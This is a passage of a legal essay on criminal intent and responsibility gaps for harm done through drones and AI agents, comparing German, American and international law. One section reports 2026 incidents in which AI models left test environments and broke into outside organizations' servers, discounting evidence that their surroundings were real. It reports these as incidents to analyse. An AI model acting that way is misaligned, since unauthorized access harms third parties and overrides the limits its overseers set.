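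Relying on the total awkwardly treats equally dangerous drones differently. A commander with ten of the same drones has less than a 10 per cent chance of any such killing, so under the Court's standard he would lack the intent that the general has. The general does know that he will cause more deaths, but a commander who used the ten drones a hundred times would cause as many and might never be virtually certain of a killing on any single mission.

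### A target without a method

The director in Case B has no error rate to consider. The director told the agents to meet the target by whatever means worked. If the director secretly wanted them to deceive borrowers, the mental element would be present in any legal system, and prosecutors would only have to prove it.

If the director had no such wish, virtual certainty would require knowing that the agents could hardly reach the target honestly, not just that it was ambitious. The director might have known this from a collections manager's report that borrowers were already paying all they could afford. The target would then resemble Lubanga's plan, which included lawful aims but was bound to lead to crimes.

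German law would make a conviction easier. Fraud requires the aim of gaining an unlawful financial benefit for oneself or someone else, and the director wanted the money for the lender. For the deception itself, conditional intent is enough, which means that the director recognized that the agents might deceive borrowers and accepted this. The court could consider the words "by whatever means work", the fact that nobody read the letters, any complaints that reached the director and a sudden rise in collections, though none of these proves acceptance by itself. A director who never thought about deception would lack this intent, however obvious the danger was.

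In the United States, many federal courts treat reckless indifference to the truth as evidence of an intent to defraud. Prosecutors can also rely on wilful blindness. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that this requires a person to believe a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A director who tells staff to stop forwarding borrowers' complaints has taken such a step, but one who only looks at the weekly figures has not.

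Leaders may sometimes set vague goals to avoid knowing how they will be met. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated far more when a machine reported die rolls for them and they could set its dial between accuracy and profit than when they reported the rolls themselves. This gives investigators a reason to ask why a leader left the method open, but it does not show what any particular leader was thinking.

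The director must also have the required intent at the time of the criminal act. If the director set the target in January and learned of the forged letters in March, the later knowledge does not turn the January instruction into fraud, though it could make the director guilty by omission. Setting a target for the next quarter with that knowledge would be a new act, which prosecutors could charge without relying on an omission.

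### Break-ins that nobody ordered

*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) describes events much like Case C that four companies reported in 2026. In July OpenAI revealed that one of its systems had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers to get information for a task. Anthropic then reported that its models had entered the systems of three other organizations during tests. Meta blamed a misconfigured test for a similar intrusion by one of its models, and Google made a comparable disclosure.

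The companies described the intrusions as accidents. According to Anthropic's own *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which covers four incidents, its models had been told they were in a simulation, discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and pursued their tasks recklessly. Recklessness can be enough to convict a person, but no court attributes a mental element to a model, and the model's recklessness does not become the engineers' recklessness.

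In August, Stan (2026) wrote in *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* that nobody could yet say who was liable. By late September, American officials had given some idea of whom they wanted to prosecute. Tucker reports that FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create such models in order to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke the criminal law. The FBI had not publicly announced any investigation into the intrusions.

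Former prosecutors disagreed about how far existing law reaches. Michael Zweiback, who once led a cybercrime section in Los Angeles, thought the Justice Department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. Kiran Raj, a former senior official at the department, considered it "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies had intended the intrusions. He also thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's apparent intentions to the companies.

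Raj has the better argument under the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One of its offences covers recklessly damaging a computer, but only if the person intentionally gained unauthorized access. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove that someone intended the access, even if the damage was reckless. Zweiback's view would be stronger under other laws, or if evidence emerged that managers knew a test could reach outside systems and ran it anyway.

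Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to a tiger's owner who does not lock its cage, though he doubted that this was entirely fair to the models. The comparison is a good argument for liability based on carelessness, but an owner who forgets the lock does not intend the tiger to maul anyone, and the crime of hacking normally requires intent.

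The engineers in Case C are closer to intent than the tiger's owner, because they wanted the agent to break into a network and were mistaken only about whose network it was. They are like an actor on a film set who means to pull a gun's trigger but not to shoot anyone, because he believes the gun contains blanks. At OpenAI, by Tucker's account, nobody appears to have directed the system at an outside network.

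If one engineer in Case C had suspected that the test was connected to the internet and decided that it did not matter, the verdict could differ between countries. Conditional intent is enough for the German offence of gaining unauthorized access to protected data, so the engineer might be guilty there. An American prosecutor would still have to persuade a jury that the engineer accessed the outside firm's computers intentionally.

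A company that runs a thousand tests and knows that one set-up in a hundred is faulty can hardly trust that every test will stay closed. Since the disclosures, developers cannot plausibly claim that they never considered such an escape. But a developer can know that escapes happen without believing that a particular test is open, and an engineer who has checked the connection has good grounds for believing that the test is closed.

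### Which gaps control over an organization can close

*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* recounts that the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for learning machines in 2004 and that Robert Sparrow later applied it to autonomous weapons. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) describes the gap as a missing mental element, whether an algorithm carries out the conduct or a human does so while relying on an algorithm.

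Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, thinks that critics of autonomous weapons make too much of this gap. A soldier who attacks a vehicle, honestly believing it to be an enemy tank, commits no war crime either. Heller argues that a gap is a reason for concern only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. Bo replies that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable. She adds that the comparison is difficult because there are few statistics on human errors, and because human and machine errors cause one another.

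Heller is right that an unpunished accident is not necessarily a failure of the law. His comparison with the honest soldier fits the engineers in Case C well but the general with a thousand drones badly, because the general knows roughly how many surrendered soldiers will die.

A leader's control over an organization can help establish criminal responsibility when the leader has the required intent but no guilty human carried out the act. The minister in Case A is the clearest example. In the Katanga decision, the International Criminal Court (2008) described an organization that works "as if it were automatic", whoever its members are, and held that a leader who gives orders within it bears a different kind of responsibility from someone who merely orders a crime. This reasoning links the leader to what others do. Treating agents as tools makes the same link more simply when no knowing human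 stands between the leader and the harm.

Under either view, the engineers are not guilty as indirect perpetrators if nobody foresaw a break-in, because every form of perpetration requires the mental element of the crime. Only a different offence, such as one based on negligence or directed at the company, could apply. Coco reports a proposal by Christine Carpenter to impose liability without fault for exceptionally dangerous AI-enabled attacks. That would punish even people who had taken every reasonable precaution, which is difficult to justify for crimes as grave as those tried in The Hague.

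A leader may foresee a serious risk of a crime without being certain that it will happen. Roxin's theory might establish that the general controlled his fleet, but he would still escape conviction if the court required virtual certainty about each death. Conditional intent or recklessness could support a conviction, and judges or legislators can adopt either standard without changing the law on perpetrators.

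Knowledge may also be spread among several people. Suppose the developer's testers know that the model sometimes invents legal documents, the lender's technician knows that nobody reads the letters, and the director knows that the target is unrealistic. Together they knew enough to predict the fraud, but none of them did. Having authority over the technician does not mean the director knows what the technician knows, let alone what testers at another company know. Bo fears that in such cases courts will blame whoever was closest to the harm, as investigators have sometimes blamed pilots for failures of automated aircraft. When she wrote in 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system.

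Control can still be evidence of knowledge. AI agents usually leave records of what they do, and a director who received a daily summary of the letters would find it hard to deny knowing about them. But if a court treated access to records the director never opened as proof of knowledge, it would in effect convict people of intentional crimes because they should have known.
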